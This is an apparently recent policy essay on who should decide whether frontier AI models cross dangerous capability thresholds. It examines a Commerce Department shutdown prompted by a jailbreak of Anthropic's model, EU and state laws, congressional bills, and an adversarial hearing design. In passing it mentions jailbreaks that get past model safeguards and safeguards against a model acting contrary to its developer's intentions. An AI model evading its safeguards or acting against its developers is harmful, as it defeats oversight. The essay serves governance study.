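Marshall also objected that nobody could challenge the state's psychiatrists. In June the equivalent expert was whoever told the Commerce Department that the jailbreak was dangerous. It would have helped a lot to ask that expert whether a user could have found the same flaws with a model already on the market. Anthropic said it had checked and that a user could have. If the department had a good reply, it never had to share it with anyone outside the government.

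Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Earlier evidence weighed against the decision. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, observed that the United States and Britain had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic said that these governments, outside firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities. A new jailbreak can rightly outweigh those failed attempts only if it is serious, and the parties disputed whether this one was.

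Challenging the NSA's assessments would be harder still. Its benchmarks are classified, and under the order, officials are to share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". De Mooy also mentioned reports that the administration had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing office, to stop publishing its assessments of models. If a fault in a classified test made a model score too high, the developer might never learn enough to point out the fault.

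### The government's own interests

Taking the decision away from a developer removes the profit motive, but the government has other interests because it buys and uses frontier models. The Congressional Research Service reported that three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies, which include the NSA, to cooperate with AI companies so that agency staff could widely use the best frontier models. The NSA's Director would therefore be judging products that the agency wants, made by companies whose cooperation it needs.

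The government also competes with other states. Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier draft in May because he disliked the text, and told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). An official who shares this worry will see every week of delay as a gain for China, and so has a reason to lean towards clearing models, as a developer who wants sales does.

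An official can also be biased against a particular company. In February the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over the terms on which the military could use its models, and the two were still in court when the Commerce letter arrived. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter. Rozenshtein added that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. If that is right, it is the hardest fact to reconcile with the government's account, because a danger that comes from a model's capabilities should not depend on who made it.

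Both biases shift the threshold in the earlier formula, under which withholding a model is better when the probability of danger exceeds *D* / (*D* + *H*). Suppose again that a wrongful release (*H*) does 99 times as much harm as a wrongful delay (*D*), so the right threshold is 1 per cent. An official who fears losing a race with China might count each delay as ten times worse than it is. This raises the threshold to 10/109, or about 9 per cent, so the official would allow the release of a model with a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. An official who dislikes the developer might count only a tenth of its losses. This lowers the threshold to 0.1/99.1, or about 0.1 per cent, so the official would block a model with a 0.5 per cent chance of being dangerous, which should be released. One administration could make both mistakes at once, about different companies.

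The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's motives. In August a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 a divided appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. Neither ruling concerned the export letter, which came from a different department under a different law, so neither can show that the letter was a pretext.

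Under the test that the U.S. Supreme Court applied to the Ohio mayors, it is enough that the official's position would tempt an average person to be unfair. Nobody has to show that the official was actually unfair. Marshall worried about a Governor whose own subordinates had prosecuted Ford. In June the Commerce Secretary answered to a president whose lawyers were fighting Anthropic in court, and the NSA, which decides what counts as a covered model, is part of the Pentagon.

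A neutral judge would have helped the government too. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thought the order might reflect a legitimate cybersecurity concern, and the Center for American Progress accepted that another administration might have done the same. But because the official who found the danger worked for one side of a bitter dispute, many people assumed the finding was revenge. A company or an allied government may be slower to believe the next warning, even if it is correct.

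So far the case for a neutral adjudicator has rested mainly on false clearance, the mistake a developer is tempted to make. False alarms also do harm. If Anthropic's account is accurate, one in June took a product away from hundreds of millions of people, by the company's count, including defenders who find and fix flaws. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quoted a cybersecurity researcher who called the decision "an own goal" for national defence. Developers therefore have their own reason to want a judge who is neither the company nor the president's appointee.

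### What a court can review

Anthropic could not simply ask a judge to decide whether the jailbreak was dangerous. The Administrative Procedure Act requires most federal agencies to take public comments, in most cases, before making a rule, and it lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions. Congress exempted export controls from nearly all of this. The relevant section, in Justia's *Administrative procedure* (2024), removes both the rules on how agencies decide and the chapter on court review, with two exceptions that concern penalties. The exemption is old. The National Academies noted that the 1979 export statute was the only major one that also shielded the Commerce Department from this kind of review.

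A company can still argue that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. The first argument looks fairly strong. The department can control exports, and inside the United States an export means the "release" of technology to a foreigner. The Harvard Law Review essay explained that someone who uses a model over the internet sees only its answers, not its weights or code. Under the department's own rules, merely potential access to a technology does not count as a release, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its control.

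The government could reply that a model's answers leak the technology, because a rival can train a copy of the model on large numbers of them, a process known as distillation. The essay responds that people can also, with great effort, reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the department's rules don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a release. Rozenshtein added that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because existing law did not clearly cover it. He still thought the letter had a plausible legal basis, especially if the department was trying to control dangerous outputs.

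Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued over the letter on June 23, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, and courts usually won't rule on a dispute that has ended. This makes the power hard to challenge in court, because an official can impose a shutdown and lift it a few weeks later, before any judge rules on it. In the Pentagon case, by comparison, the California ruling came about six months after the designation.

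Even a successful lawsuit would mostly have settled whether the department had the power to act. A judge might have looked at its motives if Anthropic had alleged retaliation, but would probably not have examined the finding about the jailbreak. Marshall thought it extraordinary that Florida let an official make a decisive finding that no court could review. Export law comes close to giving officials the same power over findings about AI models, although a developer's loss is much smaller and easier to reverse.

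### The case for letting officials decide

The best argument for letting the government decide alone is that it knows things nobody else does. An intelligence agency may have learned that a foreign group is looking for the very ability that a new model has, and it can't publish this without revealing how it knows. A developer that judges the risk without such information is partly guessing. This is a strong reason to give the NSA a large role and to keep some evidence secret from the public, but an agency can tell a neutral decision-maker what it knows without having the final say. The argument is also a weak defence of the June letter, since both sides say the evidence was a demonstration by a private company.

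The need for speed is a better defence of the letter. If the jailbreak had been able to produce cyber weapons, a month of hearings would have allowed a month of attacks. American law has long let officials act first in an emergency, for instance by seizing spoiled food, as long as the owner gets a hearing soon afterwards. The fault in June was that the government didn't have to hold a hearing afterwards. The shutdown ended after nineteen days because the government chose to end it, and no deadline would have forced the government to justify a longer one.

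Elected officials also have authority that METR or an industry body lacks, because voters can remove them. Whether to accept a one per cent chance of a catastrophe in return for a very useful product is a political question, and it would be odd to leave it to a panel of specialists. This argument supports letting officials set the threshold and choose the response, but not letting them alone judge whether a model has crossed it, since whether a particular jailbreak works doesn't depend on what voters want. Voters also can't hold anyone responsible for criteria they aren't allowed to read.

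Finally, the order is voluntary, which has advantages. The Congressional Research Service thought early access could help agencies find weaknesses sooner and give companies closer cooperation on security. A developer that truly could say no would need few procedural rights, so voluntariness would be a convincing defence of the order if the government promised not to use export letters against companies that declined.

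### What the critics ask for

Few of the critics oppose any government role. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, conceded that security review before release is reasonable in principle. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive had called for the government to have this power, along with protection against political favouritism.

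De Mooy asked for published criteria, so that a developer could predict before a training run ended whether officials would review its model. Officials can publish criteria without revealing their methods. For decades the government published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds at which export rules applied, but kept its own assessment methods classified. Criteria for AI are harder to write because no single number measures what a model can do, but officials could at least name the kinds of ability that trigger a review. De Mooy also wanted rules for choosing the roughly 100 organisations that get early access, and yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed and with what result.

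The request for written reasons would have made the most difference in June. A letter describing the jailbreak and explaining why it was worse than what other models allowed would have given Anthropic something to answer and everyone else a basis for deciding whom to believe. Such a letter would have been harder to write about a trivial flaw, even with the sensitive details removed.

De Mooy's proposal on time limits is more doubtful. If the review period ran out, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and stated their grounds. This protects developers from endless delay, a real danger when the reviewer bears none of the losses. But it also puts the burden of proof on the government, so an agency with too few testers would clear a dangerous model by running out of time. A developer would also benefit from handing over its model slowly. A fairer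 rule would start the review period only once the developer had supplied everything the reviewers needed, and would let reviewers extend it once, for stated reasons, if the model was more capable than any they had already cleared.

The last request is for an appeal, which De Mooy suggested should go to "another government authority". If that authority also answered to the president, it might catch careless mistakes, but it would share any interest that influenced the first decision. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, warned before the order existed that review by intelligence officials and industry would be no more independent than review by a company's executives. The Center for American Progress asked for access to the courts and possibly a power for Congress to override a restriction. Members of Congress would vote on an override for political reasons, which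 suits a decision about how much risk to accept but not a finding about what a model can do. A judge would be independent of both the company and the president but would need help with the science. Congress would also first have to remove the exemption that keeps most of these cases out of court.

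## What current laws and bills say about who makes the determination

The AI laws now in force in the European Union and California leave developers to determine whether their models have crossed a capability threshold. The EU can check a developer's finding afterwards and overrule it, while California mainly requires the developer to publish it. Bills proposed in Congress would let the US government block a dangerous model, but the bills differ on whether anyone outside the company must judge a model before its release.

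These regimes can be compared by who makes the determination, who may contest it, what an outside body must be shown, and what happens if the developer gets it wrong.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act (2024) puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. It presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. With this notice, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission decides, and if it finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the class.

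The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A developer that disagrees can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, or ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons.

Article 52 closely resembles Powell's rule with the presumption reversed, and the Commission rules on the developer's showing. It is evidence that a legislature can write such a presumption and apply it to the world's largest AI companies.

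The Commission decides only whether a model belongs to a broad class. Classification requires the developer to test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, but it doesn't stop the release. The developer is the first to judge the separate question of whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

### What the Code of Practice leaves to the developer

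Developers can show that they meet these duties by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Signing creates a presumption of compliance, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). The Code asks each developer to define tiers of risk, work out which tier its model has reached, and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a policy based on the Code might look like. In one version, a model reaches a cyberattack tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. That threshold is much easier to check than Anthropic's CB-1, but the Code doesn't prescribe it, and another developer could set a different one. In METR's example, the developer decides whether to proceed, while outside assessment "may inform decisions".

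The Code requires a developer to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for each systemic risk before release, with two exceptions. The developer can skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. After release, outside evaluators should get access to the most capable versions of the model, including its reasoning and versions with minimal safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer.

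Both exceptions have a reasonable purpose. Testing every minor update would waste the time of the few evaluators, and in some fields there may be no qualified evaluator available. But the developer judges whether its new model is as safe as the old one. To do so, it must show that the new model has gained no dangerous ability, which is the kind of claim the outside test was supposed to check.

Martino Lena also points out that developers make value judgments that look like technical methods. In some tests of what GPT-6 Astra could do, the model refused the task, and OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model was able but unwilling. This makes a false clearance less likely and a false alarm more likely. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible, but OpenAI's system card doesn't describe it as a choice about which mistake to prefer.

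As a remedy, Martino Lena proposes that the EU keep a public list of the points at which developers have to make such choices. Each developer would have to state what it chose, so that regulators could compare the choices. An adjudicator could also use the list to see where to press a developer for reasons. On its own, though, the list would leave every choice with the developer.

### How the AI Office can overrule a developer

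The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has had much stronger powers since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents (Article 91). If the documents are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92). The developer has to provide access, which can include source code. The Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market (Article 93). It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

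These powers remove the weakness Gyges saw in METR's position, since Anthropic can't send the AI Office away. The AI Office also doesn't need a developer's permission to reach its own conclusion. Before the Commission decides against a developer, it must let the developer respond, and the developer can then challenge the decision in court. Businesses that build products on a model can complain that its developer has broken the rules, but members of the public who fear a model have no similar right to demand an evaluation.

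The main gap is that a developer can release its model without waiting for the AI Office to agree. As in *Ward*, neutral review comes only after someone with a stake in the outcome has made the first decision, though the AI Office, unlike the appeal court in *Tumey*, can gather new evidence. A withdrawal order may stop further harm from a model offered as a service, but it comes too late once the developer has published the weights. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies. Those teams could notice a problem earlier.

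### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. According to TensorFeed, its strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework describing their thresholds and how they test models against them, and then follow that framework. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part, and can comply by stating that none did.

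Under California's SB 53, only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework or if it makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could therefore follow a weak framework, honestly judge a dangerous model safe to release, and owe no penalty under the law.

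An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2026, to check whether they were complying with the law. The developer would still have made the determination, and the auditor would have checked its compliance afterwards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires developers to disclose their use of outside evaluators but does not require them to hire an auditor.

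A public dispute under SB 53 has already depended on a developer's assessment of its own model. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI denied any breach, saying that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work by itself over long periods and that its tests suggested this one could not.

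OpenAI may have been right, but it had written the rule, interpreted it and made the finding on which it depended. The Midas Project could complain in public, but it had no way to get a ruling unless the attorney general took up the case.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) makes the best case for California's approach. It argues that because AI changes so fast, early rules may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed. SB 53 tries to avoid both problems by making companies produce the evidence. Companies have much of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose their reasons, and government bodies then verify what they say.

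This is a good argument against writing detailed thresholds into law today, when there is no settled way to measure many of these abilities. It is a weaker argument for letting the developer decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a state could let companies write their own thresholds and still have someone else apply them. METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private reports also showed that verification requires more than reading what a company publishes. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs better ways to evaluate models and call the law a first step.

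SB 53 has reportedly inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

These laws seem to have changed what companies publish more than how they decide. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. But the frameworks sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

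### Auditors and verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Like SB 53, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A new Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department could raise this threshold but not lower it. Ruling out a lower threshold is a mistake, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power, and a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold.

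A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a framework explaining how it chooses its thresholds, assesses models against them and decides on release. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, but the developer would still decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

The bill brings back the yearly audit from SB 1047. The developer and the auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer could not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted records and report whether the developer had substantially complied with its own framework, so a developer that followed its procedure carefully but reached the wrong answer could still pass.

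Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an independent verification organisation, a private reviewer licensed by the government. The verifier would assess at least every six months whether the company's safeguards were adequate. It would send each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company would have less chance to negotiate the wording first. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

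A verifier would be harder to ignore than METR, but its task would be difficult. The bill counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the verifier would have to answer both the factual question of what a model can do and the political question of how many cures or how much economic growth would justify the danger. A private auditor has no special authority to answer the political question.

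The verifier would also have conflicting incentives. It would have a strong reason to be careful, because the government would have to revoke its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended a suitable remedy. But the developer would still choose and hire the verifier, as the plants in Gujarat did with their auditors under the old system, and the bill doesn't provide for random assignment.

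### What a developer could contest

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of a disaster that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Unless the danger was too urgent, the developer would get notice and a chance to respond or fix the problem beforehand.

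The developer could apply for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The developer would see all the information on which the order was based, and the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order would need written reasons and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

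Anthropic had almost none of these protections in June, when it had to guess which report had prompted the Commerce Department's letter. Under the bill, a developer could present its case, which would meet Marshall's first objection in *Ford*, and could see and respond to the evidence, which would meet much of his second. The bill would not meet his third, because the Secretary who issued the order would also decide whether it was justified, or would choose the officer who conducted the hearing. *Withrow* suggests that courts would allow this, but a company in a dispute with the administration would have good reason to distrust the result.

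The bill would also prevent most court challenges to provisional orders. A shutdown as short as June's could therefore begin and end under one provisional order without a judge reviewing the evidence.

Another clause would make this procedure the only way for the government, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop an official from using an export letter to avoid the hearing. But an official who cited a different danger, such as the risk that a foreign power would obtain the technology, might still be able to use export law.

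The burden of proof creates a more serious problem. Under this bill, nobody outside the company has to establish that a new model is safe enough before release, so the government bears the burden from the start. That makes sense when the government wants to shut down a product people already use, but with a new model it means weak testing would favour the developer. Only the developer can ask for a hearing, and the bill gives people who fear a model no way to contest a decision to leave it alone.

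### The judgment that nobody has to make

In August, Sexton (2026) argued in *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the centrist think tank Third Way, that neither the FRONTIER Act nor an earlier draft by the same two representatives requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before it reaches the public.

The earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026, also relied on independent verification organisations. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of both texts, explains that the FRONTIER Act divided developers into three groups by size instead of two and narrowed the override to safety disclosures, audits and incident reports. Those are nonetheless the main subjects of SB 53. The analysis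 calls the FRONTIER Act "a visibility bill at heart", backed by the threat of its emergency power.

Sexton wants every frontier model reviewed before release and any model that fails the review kept off the market. Either a licensed private verifier or the government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could do the review. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but it might work slowly, and a White House could interfere with it. Private verifiers might be quicker and less political, but they could end up approving models without real scrutiny because developers pay them. Sexton thinks CAISI's budget of $15 million is far too small and asks for at least $100 million a year.

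Unlike the FRONTIER Act, this proposal specifies who would make the determination. Sexton says decisions to block a model should be temporary, as reversible as possible, and understandable to the public. But the memo describes no hearing or appeal, and it assigns nobody to argue against the reviewer's first impression. CAISI would be better informed than the official who sent the June letter, though it belongs to the same department.

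In its August blueprint, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes that government examiners first check developers against binding federal standards. Accredited private verifiers would join them only once their market was strong enough to "resist capture" by the industry. That order seems right, because a few very rich customers could easily influence a new market. OpenAI's June blueprint also relies on certified assessors, but Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that neither the assessors nor the evaluation methods they would need exist yet.

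*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy paper published in November that names no author or organisation, proposes a different approach. It compares AI to nuclear materials and dangerous germs. Within six months, federal agencies would publish a common hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models, to check that the safeguards match the danger.

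Under a common scale, companies would no longer write the thresholds. But the paper doesn't say who would assign a model to a level, whether an examiner could stop a release, or how a company could object. It calls the examiners independent, and they would be independent of the company. But they would still be federal staff, and the paper proposes nothing to protect them from an administration that wants a particular answer.

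### Congress after the midterm elections

Senators were also working on legislation before the elections. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a September draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models, imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state laws. In a letter published by ARI (2026) that month, a coalition asked senators to have the government set binding standards, require independent audits and leave stronger state laws alone. In October Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

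Democrats won Congress in November and take control in January 2027. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by December 4. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, but it still sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

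Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest towards taking the decision away from developers. A company would need government approval to release an advanced model, and private verifiers would examine the model. The developer could no longer clear its own model by finding it below a threshold.

The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then a discussion draft. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the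 three bills, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that seven of the 26 founding members of a new House group on AI safety are Republicans. This suggests some wider support, but President Trump could still veto a bill. Both the SAFE and MONITOR proposals give the final power to the executive branch, so they would replace the developer's conflict of interest with the government's unless Congress added an independent decision-maker.

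The table compares the laws in force with the July version of the FRONTIER Act and the two policy papers.

| Regime | Who makes the determination? | Who may contest it? | What must an outside body see? | What if the developer is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 (systemic risk class only) | The Commission | The developer | The developer's notification and any arguments against classification | The model stays in the class and the extra duties apply |
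| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, after classification | **The developer**, though the EU can overrule it | The AI Office. The developer can challenge the EU's decision in court | The model, through outside evaluators with two exceptions. The AI Office can also demand access | Corrective measures, withdrawal or fines |
| California's SB 53 | **The developer** | Only the attorney general can sue, over a breach of the law | The published framework and a summary of the results | Up to $1 million per violation, but no penalty for a reasonable mistake made in good faith |
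| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | **The developer**, unless the Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | The developer can contest an emergency order | Company records, through yearly audits and, for the largest developers, reports at least every six months | An emergency order if the danger is imminent |
| Third Way's proposal | CAISI or a licensed verifier | Not stated | The model, before release | The model stays off the market |
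| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Not stated, though federal agencies would set the levels | Not stated | Models and facilities, through federal examiners | Possible liability for hiding or recklessly ignoring risks in defence AI |

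## An adversarial procedure for threshold determinations, step by step

The AI laws in Europe and California don't assign anyone to argue that a model has crossed a threshold, and the FRONTIER Act wouldn't either. A procedure that follows *Ford* would need two new roles. An opposing advocate would argue that the model has crossed the threshold, and an adjudicator would hear both the advocate and the developer before deciding. No country has tried this with AI, but nuclear regulators, drug regulators and courts that handle secret evidence already use most parts of the procedure.

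Powell would have accepted an impartial officer or board that considers both sides' evidence, mostly in writing. Marshall, who had only four votes, also wanted someone to question the experts. The table adapts each approach to AI, but neither justice discussed most of its details.

| Part | Minimum version, after Powell | Fuller version, after Marshall |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A developer's claim that a new, more capable model is below a threshold | The same claim, or a plan to use the model widely inside the company |
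| Who decides | One impartial officer with a scientific adviser | One lawyer and two scientists |
| Who opposes | An outside evaluator, in writing | A publicly funded advocate with a team of testers |
| Access | Questions to the model with its safeguards off | Retraining the model and reading the developer's test methods, with more if the panel orders it |
| Experts | Written reports from both sides | Written reports, then questions from the panel and the other side |
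| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days, with one extension for stated reasons |
| Reasons | A short written decision | A full decision and a public version |
| Appeal | A court, on errors of law | A second panel on the facts, then a court |
| Reopening | A major change to the model | A major change, or new evidence from anyone |

### Kantrowitz's science court

The closest earlier proposal is the "science court". Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist, suggested it in 1967, and in 1976 a task force of presidential advisers recommended testing the idea. Scientists on each side of a technical dispute would argue before judges from neighbouring disciplines who had no part in the dispute. Kantrowitz explained in *Science Court Experiment* (1977) that the court would find the facts but would not make or recommend any public decision.

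Nobody ever ran a full-scale test of the science court. The name put people off, because it suggested officials ruling on scientific truth, as the Church had done with Galileo. Critics also doubted that anyone could separate the facts of a public controversy from the values. Minnesota's governor offered a science court to farmers fighting a high-voltage power line, but the two sides never agreed on which questions it should answer. Martin (1977), in *The Proposed "Science Court"*, defended Kantrowitz's model and worked through an imaginary case, but asked whether it was worth the trouble. Kantrowitz was still arguing for the idea in *Elitism vs. Checks and Balances in Communicating Scientific Information to the Public* (1993).

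There were smaller attempts at a science court. The Federation of American Scientists organised one to advise the World Bank on global warming. A contributor to The Scientist's *Science Court*, who had thought the idea worth trying, took part and came away "much discouraged", complaining of the proceeding's "litigious, adversarial nature".

A threshold determination avoids some of these problems. Either side could walk away from the science court because it had no fixed question and no decision depended on its answer. A binding capability threshold sets the question in advance, and the developer can't release the model freely until it is answered. The complaint about contests between scientists is harder to dismiss, and it affects how the panel should question experts.

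### What starts a hearing

A hearing on an unreleased model can't depend on complaints from outsiders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has a partial solution. Its hearings usually start when residents, states, tribes or campaign groups object to an application. But according to the NRC's *ASLBP Responsibilities*, some facilities, such as uranium enrichment plants, need a hearing even if nobody objects. In those hearings, the judges choose the issues themselves after reading the application and the staff's safety and environmental reviews.

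A hearing on a frontier model could start automatically in the same way, whenever a developer wants to clear a model more capable than any the panel has cleared. The developer would file a list of specific, testable claims, such as that science graduates with the model complete no more of five laboratory tasks than graduates with a search engine. A claim that the model "poses no serious biological risk" would be too vague to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify what the developer asserts.

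### Who sits on the panel

An NRC licensing board usually has three judges: a lawyer who knows how to run hearings and two experts in the relevant science. For a biological threshold, the scientists could be a microbiologist and a specialist in testing language models. The scientists would notice a badly designed test, and the lawyer would keep them to the question set by the threshold. One of the psychiatrists who examined Ford seems to have missed the legal question in that case.

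Critics can object that hardly anyone is qualified. Few people know how to get the most out of a frontier model, and many of those who do have worked for a developer or own shares in one. The US Food and Drug Administration has the same difficulty finding outside scientists for the advisory committees that review new drugs, and it can grant a waiver to an expert with a financial interest if it needs the expertise badly enough. Kantrowitz's judges from neighbouring disciplines are a better solution, because they can follow the argument without having taken a side.

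The shortage of neutral scientists is less serious than it looks, because only the judges have to be neutral. A developer's former employee can still testify, since the other side can point out the connection. If a dozen models a year needed hearings, with two scientists on each panel, six scientists could fill all 24 places by sitting four times each. Finding even six might be hard, because developers pay far more than governments do, and a rule against joining a developer soon afterwards would put some candidates off.

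The FDA's committees also show the weakness of a panel that can only advise. In November 2020 one of them considered aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease that had succeeded in one large trial and failed in another. The FDA asked whether the successful trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven members said no, and the other was uncertain. Seven months later the agency approved the drug by a different legal route, based on the drug's effect on plaques in the brain, and three members resigned. The FDA had the right to disagree with its advisers, but if an AI panel could only advise, whoever received the advice would still make the determination.

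### The opposing advocate

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the government may spy on suspected foreign agents, and for decades its judges normally heard only from the government. A 2015 statute lets them appoint outsiders with security clearances to argue for privacy or explain technology. These advocates mostly appear in cases that raise new legal questions. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, without appointing an advocate. The Justice Department's inspector general later found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the government's applications, and some of the omitted facts favoured Page.

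A judge who reads only one side's papers may not realise that there is anything to dispute. An AI panel should therefore have an advocate in every case, and the advocate should check the facts as well as the law.

British courts use "special advocates" when the government relies on secret evidence, for example to deport someone on national security grounds. These barristers see the secret material, but afterwards they can't discuss the case with the person they are defending without the court's permission. They can still be useful. In 2006 a barrister who was special advocate in two cases noticed that the government had given contradictory accounts of the same forged passport. But in 2011 most of the country's special advocates told the government that such hearings were inherently unfair, and they have long complained that they can't easily call their own experts.

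The ban on talking to the client would do less damage in an AI hearing, because the advocate would represent the public rather than an individual client. The lack of experts would do more damage, because an advocate without testers could only criticise what the developer chose to measure. Testing is expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a rigorous hacking test would require buying information about undisclosed software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A levy on developers could cover such costs, as long as a public body collected and spent the money.

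The advocate also shouldn't depend on developers' goodwill the way METR does. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on outside testing signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. An opposing advocate needs both because its reports would nearly always be unflattering.

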